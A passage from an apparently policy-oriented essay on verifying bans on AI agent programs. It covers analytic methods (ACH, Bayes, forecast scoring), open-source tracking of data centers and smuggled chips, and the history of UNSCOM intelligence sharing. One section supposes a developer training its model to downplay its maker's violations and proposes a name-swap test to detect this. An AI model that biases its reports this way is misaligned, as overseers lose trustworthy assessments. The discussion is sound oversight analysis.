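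Changing a single rating could break the tie. An analyst who thought the logs highly inconsistent with an agent program would rate them −2, which would put the lawful project first. A colleague who rated the former employee's accusation −2 against the lawful project would put the agent program first. The two might agree about every fact in the file and differ only in how readily they use the lowest rating.

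Applying Bayes' rule instead requires a percentage in each cell for how often a company of that kind would show that sign. The starting shares below keep the earlier guesses of 1% for agent programs and 5% for hidden tools, and add 5% for stockpilers. The other percentages are also guesses, and the calculation treats the signs as independent given each explanation.

| | Agent program | Permitted product | Secret lawful project | Stockpiling |
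|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 1% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| Bought extra chips | 60% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Will not explain the purchase | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Most of the chips are running | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Bought practice environments | 90% | 45% | 90% | 10% |
| Recruited agent specialists quietly | 40% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Former employee alleges agents | 40% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
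| Sampled logs show human approval | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Final probability** | **10%** | **14%** | **76%** | **under 1%** |

The secret lawful project is now 7.5 times as likely as the agent program. It was five times as common to begin with, and the evidence multiplies that ratio by 1.5, because the logs weaken the case for an agent program more than the accusation strengthens it. ACH doesn't account for how common each explanation is, and its ratings are too coarse to show the factor of 1.5. It also ranks the agent program above the permitted product, although the product is slightly more likely.

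Removing the first two signs was also a mistake. A sign can be consistent with every explanation and still be more common under some of them. By these guesses, agent programs buy extra chips twice as often as companies with an ordinary product. Leaving out the purchase and the silence would raise the probability of a permitted product from 14% to 33%. Analysts can safely drop a row only if its percentages are about the same for every explanation.

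Analysts are told to count only inconsistencies because people collect support for a favourite theory too easily. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's advice to test theories by trying to refute them. But hardly any sign could refute a claim about what one company is doing in one building, the way one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel, whose experiment is described below, a British defence handbook has departed from the rule. In its version, analysts score from 0 to 4 how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores. This is closer to Bayes' rule, and would match it if the scores were logarithms of those likelihoods and analysts also added the logarithm of the base rate.

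### What the experiments found

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research corporation 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Twelve of the 24 had worked as intelligence analysts. The evidence came in four batches, and after each batch everyone divided 100 points among three possible causes. Half the participants learned ACH and filled in the matrix as they read, while the others filled it in only at the end.

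Nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, so the researchers could not score accuracy. Instead, they measured confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. They calculated the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause and how strongly that person then rated the next batch of evidence as supporting it. Among people with no experience of analysis, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it, a large improvement. Among the former analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Each of the four groups had only five or seven members, so even the large improvement is uncertain. Lehner, one of the researchers, republished the work with colleagues in 2008, and reviewers sometimes cite the two versions separately.

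Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle with a right answer. The analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 traits were in each. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the third tribe and 31% to the fourth. The researchers randomly chose 25 analysts to learn analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a half-day course and use it on the puzzle. The other 25 worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

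Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about 6 in either group. Only 3 of the ACH group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the others. The puzzle's very unequal base rates may have put ACH at a disadvantage, because the method leaves base rates out. The same disadvantage would apply to the search for agent programs, which are presumably rare.

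Many of the trained analysts did not really follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the course taught, and only 1 applied the rating scale consistently. However, 20 took some account of how well each item separated the tribes, compared with 8 of the untrained group, and 15 checked whether their conclusion was sensitive to a change in assumptions, compared with 1 of the untrained group.

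Afterwards all 50 analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. Each analyst's probabilities should total 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, which is not a statistically significant difference. Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which traits were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate. These figures come from the same people on the same day as the choice of tribe, so they are not a second experiment.

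Notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website where readers annotate documents, list the participants in seven studies of ACH, two of which report on these 50 analysts. Whitesmith's participants were 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students at King's College London. She tested the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office teaches, using a case adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. She found no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence mattered, but an experiment of that size would miss a medium-sized effect more than half the time. The possibility that somebody was lying had the most effect on how credible people found a report.

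Among the other studies, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) used 191 law students and a criminal case, and *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used sources that varied in reliability, as an AI agency's informants would. The review discussed in the notes concluded that no study had shown an overall benefit to intelligence analysis. Most of the samples were small and few participants were analysts, so ACH may still help with some kinds of problem. But its promoters called it proven without evidence of an overall benefit, and they have not produced any since.

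### The case for the defence

Supporters reply that a matrix has purposes besides accuracy. It shows colleagues and officials how analysts reached a conclusion, and it gives a group something specific to debate. The experiments mostly tested people working alone on a single puzzle, so they could not measure either benefit.

Artner and colleagues read 63 finished papers from American intelligence agencies and found that 18 visibly used a structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. This is at best mild support for the idea that the techniques improve judgment, because the researchers did not check whether the forecasts came true and could not tell whether more careful analysts had simply chosen to use the techniques. The agencies they asked were not measuring the effects either. Many analysts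 told them that the techniques took too long.

The tribe experiment also weakens the argument from transparency, because 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Auditing those matrices would not have shown why the analysts believed what they did. As for teamwork, Dhami and colleagues mention a study in which student groups used a shared version of ACH and confirmation bias persisted in every group.

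The matrix is still worth drawing. For the translation company, it shows that neither the environments nor the quiet recruitment can distinguish an agent program from a secret lawful project, and that more logs might. An agency could keep the rows and columns, put percentages in the cells and have a computer multiply them.

### Averaging, training and keeping score

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to total 100%, while changing them as little as possible, cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Also averaging the answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts gave much of the benefit.

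These gains are less impressive beside some simple alternatives. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's error after correction. One who repeated the population shares would have had an error of about 9.5 points, nearly as good as all 50 analysts combined. Even random numbers became more accurate when the researchers corrected and averaged them, because the average moved towards 25% for each tribe. But averaging the real analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, and averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers must have contained some knowledge.

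Averaging works when people make different mistakes. If three analysts separately put the chance of an agent program at 10%, 40% and 70%, the average of 40% will usually be closer to the truth than one of their estimates picked at random. They should write down their figures before they talk, or the first confident speaker will influence the others. If all three trusted the same worthless informant, averaging won't remove the error.

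A little training in probability also seems to help. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course lasting less than an hour over four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. People who took the course had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The improvement is modest, but the course is short and was tested on forecasts of real events.

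All of this depends on recording forecasts and checking them against outcomes. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the National Academy of Sciences had urged American agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, and the tournaments followed. In Canada, Mandel and Barnes scored more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts. Such studies found that the Canadian analysts were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They did tend to be underconfident, because events they thought likely happened somewhat more often than they had forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened somewhat less often. An agency that knows its analysts are underconfident can correct their forecasts by moving the probabilities away from 50%.

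An AI agency should not apply that correction to its own analysts. The Canadian analysts were forecasting world affairs, and analysts looking for hidden agent programs might err in the opposite direction. The agency would need its own record, which would grow slowly if it could score only cases that ended in an inspection. It could also score smaller questions that are answered sooner, such as whether a supplier will confirm that an order exists, or whether a company will announce a product within six months that explains its new engineers. Success on these would not prove that analysts can recognise an agent program, but frequent errors would probably be a reason to trust their judgments about hidden programs less.

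### Words for probability

An official who reads that an agent program is "quite possible" may take this to mean 20% or 60%. American agencies have a standard for such words in Intelligence Community Directive 203, known as ICD 203:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
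| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates the probability that a claim is true from the analyst's confidence in that estimate, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. A 10% estimate based on inspections of 200 similar companies deserves more confidence than a 10% guess, and new evidence is less likely to change it. The directive does not allow analysts to combine probability and confidence in one sentence, because readers could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". An analyst could instead write: "It is unlikely that the company has an agent program. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one informant whom nobody has questioned." Artner and colleagues found that the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for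 the American agencies, routinely stated its confidence, while the CIA did so inconsistently.

The standard would suit an AI agency badly in one respect. Its two lowest bands cover everything from 1% to 20%, where most of the agency's decisions would lie. When the translation company's probability was 6%, an analyst would have had to call a program "very unlikely", and a busy official might have closed the file even though the threshold for an inspection was about 2%. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, consider verbal probabilities ineffective and recommend trying numbers wherever feasible. An agency could print both, as in "very unlikely (about 6%)".

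### AI models as analysts

An AI model could do some of this work for 300 companies in an afternoon. It could apply one rating scale to every row of a matrix, which 24 of the 25 trained analysts failed to do. It could also make sure that probabilities total 100% and estimate a base rate before reading the accusations. This consistency would not guarantee accurate judgments, since a model that followed ACH perfectly would still have ranked the agent program and the lawful project equally.

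The agency would therefore have to score models as it scores people. Old cases make a poor test because a model's training data probably includes their outcomes, which would give it the same hindsight as the CIA analysts who replayed the Cuban missile crisis. Better tests would use files from red-team exercises and questions whose answers become known only after the model is trained.

Ten answers from one model are less independent than answers from ten analysts. If the errors in the model's answers have a correlation of 0.8, the ten answers are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Models from different companies may differ more, but they were trained on much of the same text, so they could make the same error in estimating how often lawful companies buy practice environments, or all rely on the same false press story. Adding a human analyst who has called the supplier may improve the average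 more than adding another five models.

The agency would also have to choose whose model to use, and the strongest models would come from companies it was watching. A developer could train its model to play down signs of the developer's own violations. The agency could check for this by giving the model the same file twice, once with the developer's name and once with a competitor's, although the model might still recognise its maker from other details in the file.

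## What independent analysts can find from public sources

Much of the evidence an AI agency would weigh is public. Researchers without inspectors, warrants or secret files already track AI chips and data centers through satellite images, building permits, company accounts and trade records. Nobody has yet used these methods to look for forbidden agents, but people have used them to find large computing sites and smuggled chips, which a hidden program might need.

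### From a lead to a published number

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centers. The catalogue's *Methodology* describes how its analysts found some Amazon sites in Mississippi. They started with a lead from the New York Times and knew only that the sites were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

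Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Permits add details that pictures don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so their owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may give the generators' capacity, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies themselves sometimes publish the number of chips.

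If public documents don't give a site's power capacity, analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and from that work out how much power the computers can use. They then divide this by the power needed for each chip to get the number of chips. For example, if a chip draws 1,000 watts and the equipment around it adds 74%, a site with 100 megawatts for computing could hold about 57,000 chips. Analysts often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

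At one Google building in Omaha, the cooling model gave 210.5 MW, within 1% of the capacity in a permit. Where Epoch had only a rougher figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch had adjusted it to fit the same data. A broader analysis puts 80% of the power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but larger errors are possible. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

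Before publishing, the analysts compare whatever sources they have. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW. Some estimates came from reported power capacity and others from the cooling or the chips, so their agreement is fairly good evidence.

The catalogue now covers 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that this was 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch's estimate was 15% in November 2025.

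Analysts can also use satellite images to check companies' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an analyst who relied on the press release would probably have misjudged the progress of construction by months.

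### How small a site can be

Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. FAS puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so searching 100,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $1.5 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, small enough to show cleared land but not cooling fans.

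Software could do some of the searching. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every site above 10 MW in the available sample, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample is too small to show exactly where detection starts to fail. It had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and with only four smaller sites, the true detection rate for sites of that size could be as high as about 50%.

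These results concern only real data centers. If the classifier scanned a million industrial buildings, 1,000 of them large data centers, and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only 9% of the buildings it flagged would be large data centers. Most of those would be lawful, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite pictures can tell AI data centers from other kinds.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why small sites are hard to recognise. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover only 2,000 square metres, and a group of cooling towers around it would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites can use more ordinary equipment:

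| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Infrared images might reveal some sites that look ordinary in daylight. Scher and Thiergart suggest using them because a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. According to FAS, HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take such images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. However, other plants that run all night could look similar. A site just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would also be about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that Clymer's classifier could reliably find.

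### Who owns the chips

A buyer can hide a building more easily than its supplier can hide billions of dollars in sales. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to others. (They also write that the catalogued data centers held 15% of these chips, but Epoch's figure was a share of computing capacity.)

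According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, its researchers start with the chipmakers' revenue and divide the chips among customers. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, has said that about half of its data center revenue comes from a few very large cloud companies. Financial analysts have estimated each company's share, and Epoch adjusts these estimates to fit the companies' own spending. For instance, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown quickly. This is a sensible way to estimate totals, but "traced" is too strong a word for it, because nobody followed the 15.7 million chips to their buildings. The remaining 4.5 million include chips at well-known smaller companies, so they are not a count of hidden chips.

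The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, which the data lists under the cloud companies. Epoch AI's catalogue entry *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity developers use for research, training and serving customers, but it covers only five leading developers, which are the least likely to escape notice.

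### Estimating what smugglers hide

Smuggling is a harder test of public sources because smugglers try to hide. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

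The estimate uses two counts, one of smuggled chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of smuggled chips reaching buyers in China. Each smuggled chip must do both, so the two counts should give roughly the same total.

On the export side, Epoch added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations in Epoch's sources.

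Epoch therefore reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then increased the total to allow for undetected smuggling, which is the largest source of uncertainty. Its central guess was that reporters and prosecutors had detected about 25% of the smuggling, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest detection rates of 25% and 33%. Its range for the rate is 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 25% would imply a true total of 600,000, a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000. Epoch's estimate from the export end is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

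For the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers and the New York Times found nearly 100. Few reporters learned how much the dealers sold, so Epoch used a wide range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. It raised the upper limit for a few months in 2025, when demand jumped. It also allowed for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The resulting estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

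Epoch combined the two parts by repeatedly drawing a possible total from each and averaging them, with more weight on the export end, where indictments give specific quantities. The combined estimate of 660,000 is still closer to the figure from the Chinese end, because both parts allow a small chance of very large totals, which pull the average up. For example, if one draw is 400,000 and the other is 2 million, even an equally weighted average is 1.2 million.

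Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one part is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two parts err for different reasons. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The true correlation is probably between zero and perfect. Five small cases appear in both parts, but they make up only about 3% of the export total. A more serious overlap is possible, because the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may have included some of the Supermicro servers.

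Other groups' estimates are similar, but they provide less support than fully independent estimates would. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch used part of the think tank's method.

### Following particular chips

Epoch's estimate suggests how much smuggling there is, but an inspector also needs to know where to go. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used three kinds of records to look for individual transactions. Kondi works at C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade.

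Chinese government records show that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and passed through companies that lacked the proper credentials. In Southeast Asian trade data, Kondi found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Corporate records show that Megaspeed has a complicated group of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties would be a reason to investigate the missing chips, but they wouldn't show where the chips went.

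The purchases and shipments add up to about $15 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips that a document names. A seller who wrote "server" on the form would have escaped notice. However, each record gives an inspector a lead, such as a buyer, a seller or a route.

Records like these can also reveal much smaller projects than satellites can. A group of 56 chips would not show up in satellite images, but if they were all as powerful as an H100 and in one building, they would be over three times the draft treaty's limit. The buyers in this case left public records of their purchases. The people running an undeclared agent program would try to avoid this, so analysts would be more likely to find its suppliers' mistakes than its own contracts.

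### Silos and tunnels

Analysts have used public sources to study nuclear weapons for much longer. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates countries' arsenals from official documents, testimony, records released under freedom of information law, and commercial satellite images, according to its *Satellite Imagery in the Nuclear Age* (2025). In an article for the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York, one analyst compares the work to a puzzle whose pieces might include a missile's weight or a bunker's dimensions.

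In July 2021 the same analyst publicly identified a field of missile silos under construction near Hami, in western China, one of several that researchers found that summer. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* reports that the images of China's silos came from Planet, an American company that operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all the land on Earth every day. The conclusion was persuasive because it required little inference. The silos formed a regular pattern across the desert, and other experts could look at the same place and count them. The pictures did not show how many silos would hold missiles.

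In 2011, researchers at Georgetown University studied tunnels that China had built for its missile forces and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, roughly ten times the usual estimate. The tunnels were real, but critics traced the warhead figure to weak sources. A tunnel's length is weak evidence of how many warheads are inside, because an army may dig long tunnels to make a few missiles harder to find. The researchers could have tested the figure by checking whether China had produced enough plutonium and enriched uranium for that many warheads.

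Analysts can estimate how many chips a data center holds from its cooling fans. The estimate has a known margin of error, and a permit or the company's own figures can sometimes confirm it. Inferring a secret agent program from the number of chips would be less reliable, much like inferring the number of warheads from tunnels.

### From a building to an agent

Analysts can use public sources to establish that a building exists, roughly how much computing it could hold and who probably owns it. They can sometimes also trace how the chips got there, but they cannot tell from these sources whether a model trained inside is an agent. FAS notes that satellite images show only the outside of a finished building, although images taken during construction may reveal where the rows of computers will go.

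Finding a data center is very weak evidence of an agent program if its owner is allowed to have it. It is stronger evidence if the law requires owners to register their sites and this one is unregistered. Suppose 10% of agent programs and 2% of toolmakers have an unregistered site large enough to find. Finding one would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of an agent program over a toolmaker.

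People already compare permits with aerial and satellite pictures. According to FAS, xAI had permission in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The comparison worked because turbines are visible from above and both sides could agree on what one looks like. A rule against agents concerns software, which can't be photographed.

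Outsiders could still help with a case like the translation company's. One of the five signs against it was that it used more computing than its product seemed to need. A permit for backup generators or a record of imported servers could show whether that was true. Either document would make that sign more reliable, but analysts should not count it as a sixth sign.

### Pictures, money and pressure

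Independent analysts depend on companies that can withhold their satellite images. Asia Times reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, American providers delayed commercial images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, which the US Air Force was using. Protecting soldiers is an understandable reason for a delay, but a government might use the same argument to delay images of a data center that does military work. Analysts could then turn to providers in other countries or to free European images, though the free images would show a new building but little about its equipment.

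Independent analysts also need money. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to FAS. At $1,000 each, monthly images of the 96 sites in Epoch's catalogue would cost over $1.1 million a year. Some of the best information is never published because its owners can sell it. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, sells its data center model to companies. Epoch publishes its data for free but also sells research. A group that depended on AI companies or on one government for its income might be slow to investigate them, so readers should know who pays for the work. They should also know whether sources share contributors. The FAS study's author, for example, had previously contributed to Epoch's catalogue, so the two are not fully independent.

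Governments may not welcome what outsiders find. Good Authority argues that private groups can now force them to decide whether, when and how to disclose other countries' covert activities. A government negotiating an AI agreement might prefer to raise concerns about a suspicious building privately, and might press researchers or their funders to wait. It could also tip off researchers about a rival. The resulting pictures might be accurate but would mislead if nobody had looked as hard at the government's own sites.

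Publishing the methods also shows violators what to hide. Epoch's analysts rely heavily on cooling equipment, but according to its methodology, a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, but a small program would not need the most powerful chips.

Even so, open evidence is easier to share and check than secret intelligence. A government can show a commercial photograph to its allies, its parliament or the accused country without exposing a spy or revealing what its own satellites can see. Other researchers can check an analyst's calculations, as critics did with the Georgetown figure. A company suspected because someone misidentified its cooling equipment, as Epoch once did in Wisconsin, can point out the error and publish the correct specifications.

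## Passing national intelligence to international inspectors

Intelligence agencies hold evidence that does not appear in permits or commercial photographs, such as an intercepted message or an account from an engineer inside a laboratory, but they have no right to enter a foreign laboratory. International inspectors may have that right but often do not know which buildings to enter. Both would gain from working together, but a careless inspector could expose a government's informant. A government could also use inspectors to spy on things the agreement does not cover, or send them after a rival with a false tip.

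### Magnets in the desert

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this and gave the nuclear part to the IAEA, with UNSCOM's help, but neither body had spies of its own.

The first nuclear inspection team arrived in Iraq in May 1991 and found wrecked, emptied buildings. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, reports that a site called Tarmiya had a power supply far too large for a factory that supposedly made transformers. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. This evidence, together with other new information, pointed to calutrons,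 machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets.

The second team went looking for the discs. Iraq kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by the time it got in, the discs were gone. An American satellite had recorded the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992), and Washington sent a coded message to the team's leader, David Kay. The team then arrived unannounced at a second camp. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded trucks. On July 7 Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. The team had used the tip to decide where to search, and came away with photographs it could show to anybody as evidence.

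In September another tip led Kay's inspectors to two buildings in Baghdad that held papers from the bomb project, including a progress report on the weapon's design. Iraqi guards kept the team in a parking lot for four days. The inspectors phoned their findings to the US State Department from there, and the UN later apologised for this. Iraq's deputy prime minister called Kay a CIA agent. Kay denied that anyone was spying, but admitted that some teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies.

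Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, later described the arrangements in a report for the Carnegie Endowment. More than 30 governments supplied information, but fewer than five did so regularly. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq for UNSCOM. The pictures belonged to UNSCOM, but it needed American consent to share them. UNSCOM had only two photo interpreters, so Israeli interpreters helped. Ekeus does not discuss the risk that people who sort the pictures also decide which ones the inspectors see.

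### The hidden antennas

From 1996 UNSCOM also listened to Iraqi communications, because it suspected that Iraq was moving forbidden equipment ahead of its inspections. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, and said it had passed on the information about weapons and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between intelligence on the weapons and on the regime, since the same units guarded both.

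That defence has some merit, because a single intercepted conversation may cover both subjects. It would not excuse a second operation, which the Washington Post reported in March. According to Springer's summary of the story in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM had cameras in Iraqi installations that sent pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. The American technicians who installed the transmission equipment in 1996 hid antennas in it to pick up Iraqi army communications. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

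CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, both denied knowing about it. Ekeus later conceded that there had been "some clumsy efforts" to misuse the listening arrangements, which harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained the culprits nothing of value.

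Iraq had already blocked inspections in August 1998, but the disclosures made them much harder to restart. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials worried that the affair would damage other UN disarmament work too. Joseph Cirincione, writing in the Carnegie report, argues that UNSCOM lost the Security Council's support because of its special relationship with Washington and its reported part in espionage. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, with three of its five permanent members abstaining, and the new inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002. While inspectors were away, Iraq resumed work on forbidden missiles. The United States had wanted inspections more than almost any other country, so it lost more from the affair than it gained by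 intercepting some army radio traffic.

### One-way traffic

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. In *Introductory lecture*, Blix (2002) told trainee inspectors that intelligence from governments was to be "one-way traffic". UNMOVIC would report to the Security Council, not to the countries that had helped it. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid them, but UNMOVIC hired its own people and paid for them with 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN program. It also bought commercial satellite images.

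According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, all intelligence from governments came in through Blix or a single office. Staff tried to confirm each item with independent sources before using it. Blix (2002) told the Security Council in October 2002 that governments could fairly insist on no leaks, but could not expect information in return. He did allow a limited dialogue so that governments would know what information the inspectors needed.

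The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, called the rule shortsighted because a government that never hears whether its tips were right cannot tell which of its sources are reliable. Ekeus also considered feedback essential. UNMOVIC accepts that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing information, though it thinks the gain in independence was real.

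An inspection agency could settle much of this disagreement by telling governments whether their tips were right while refusing to share what its inspectors saw. Telling a government that its informant was wrong about a warehouse helps it judge the informant and reveals little about the warehouse, whereas photographs of the interior would reveal a great deal. The agency would still have to limit the number of answers, or a government could learn a rival's secrets by sending a hundred precise "tips" and noting which ones the inspectors confirmed. It should also record which answers it has given to whom, because it might otherwise receive a confirmed tip back from that government's ally and mistake it for new evidence.

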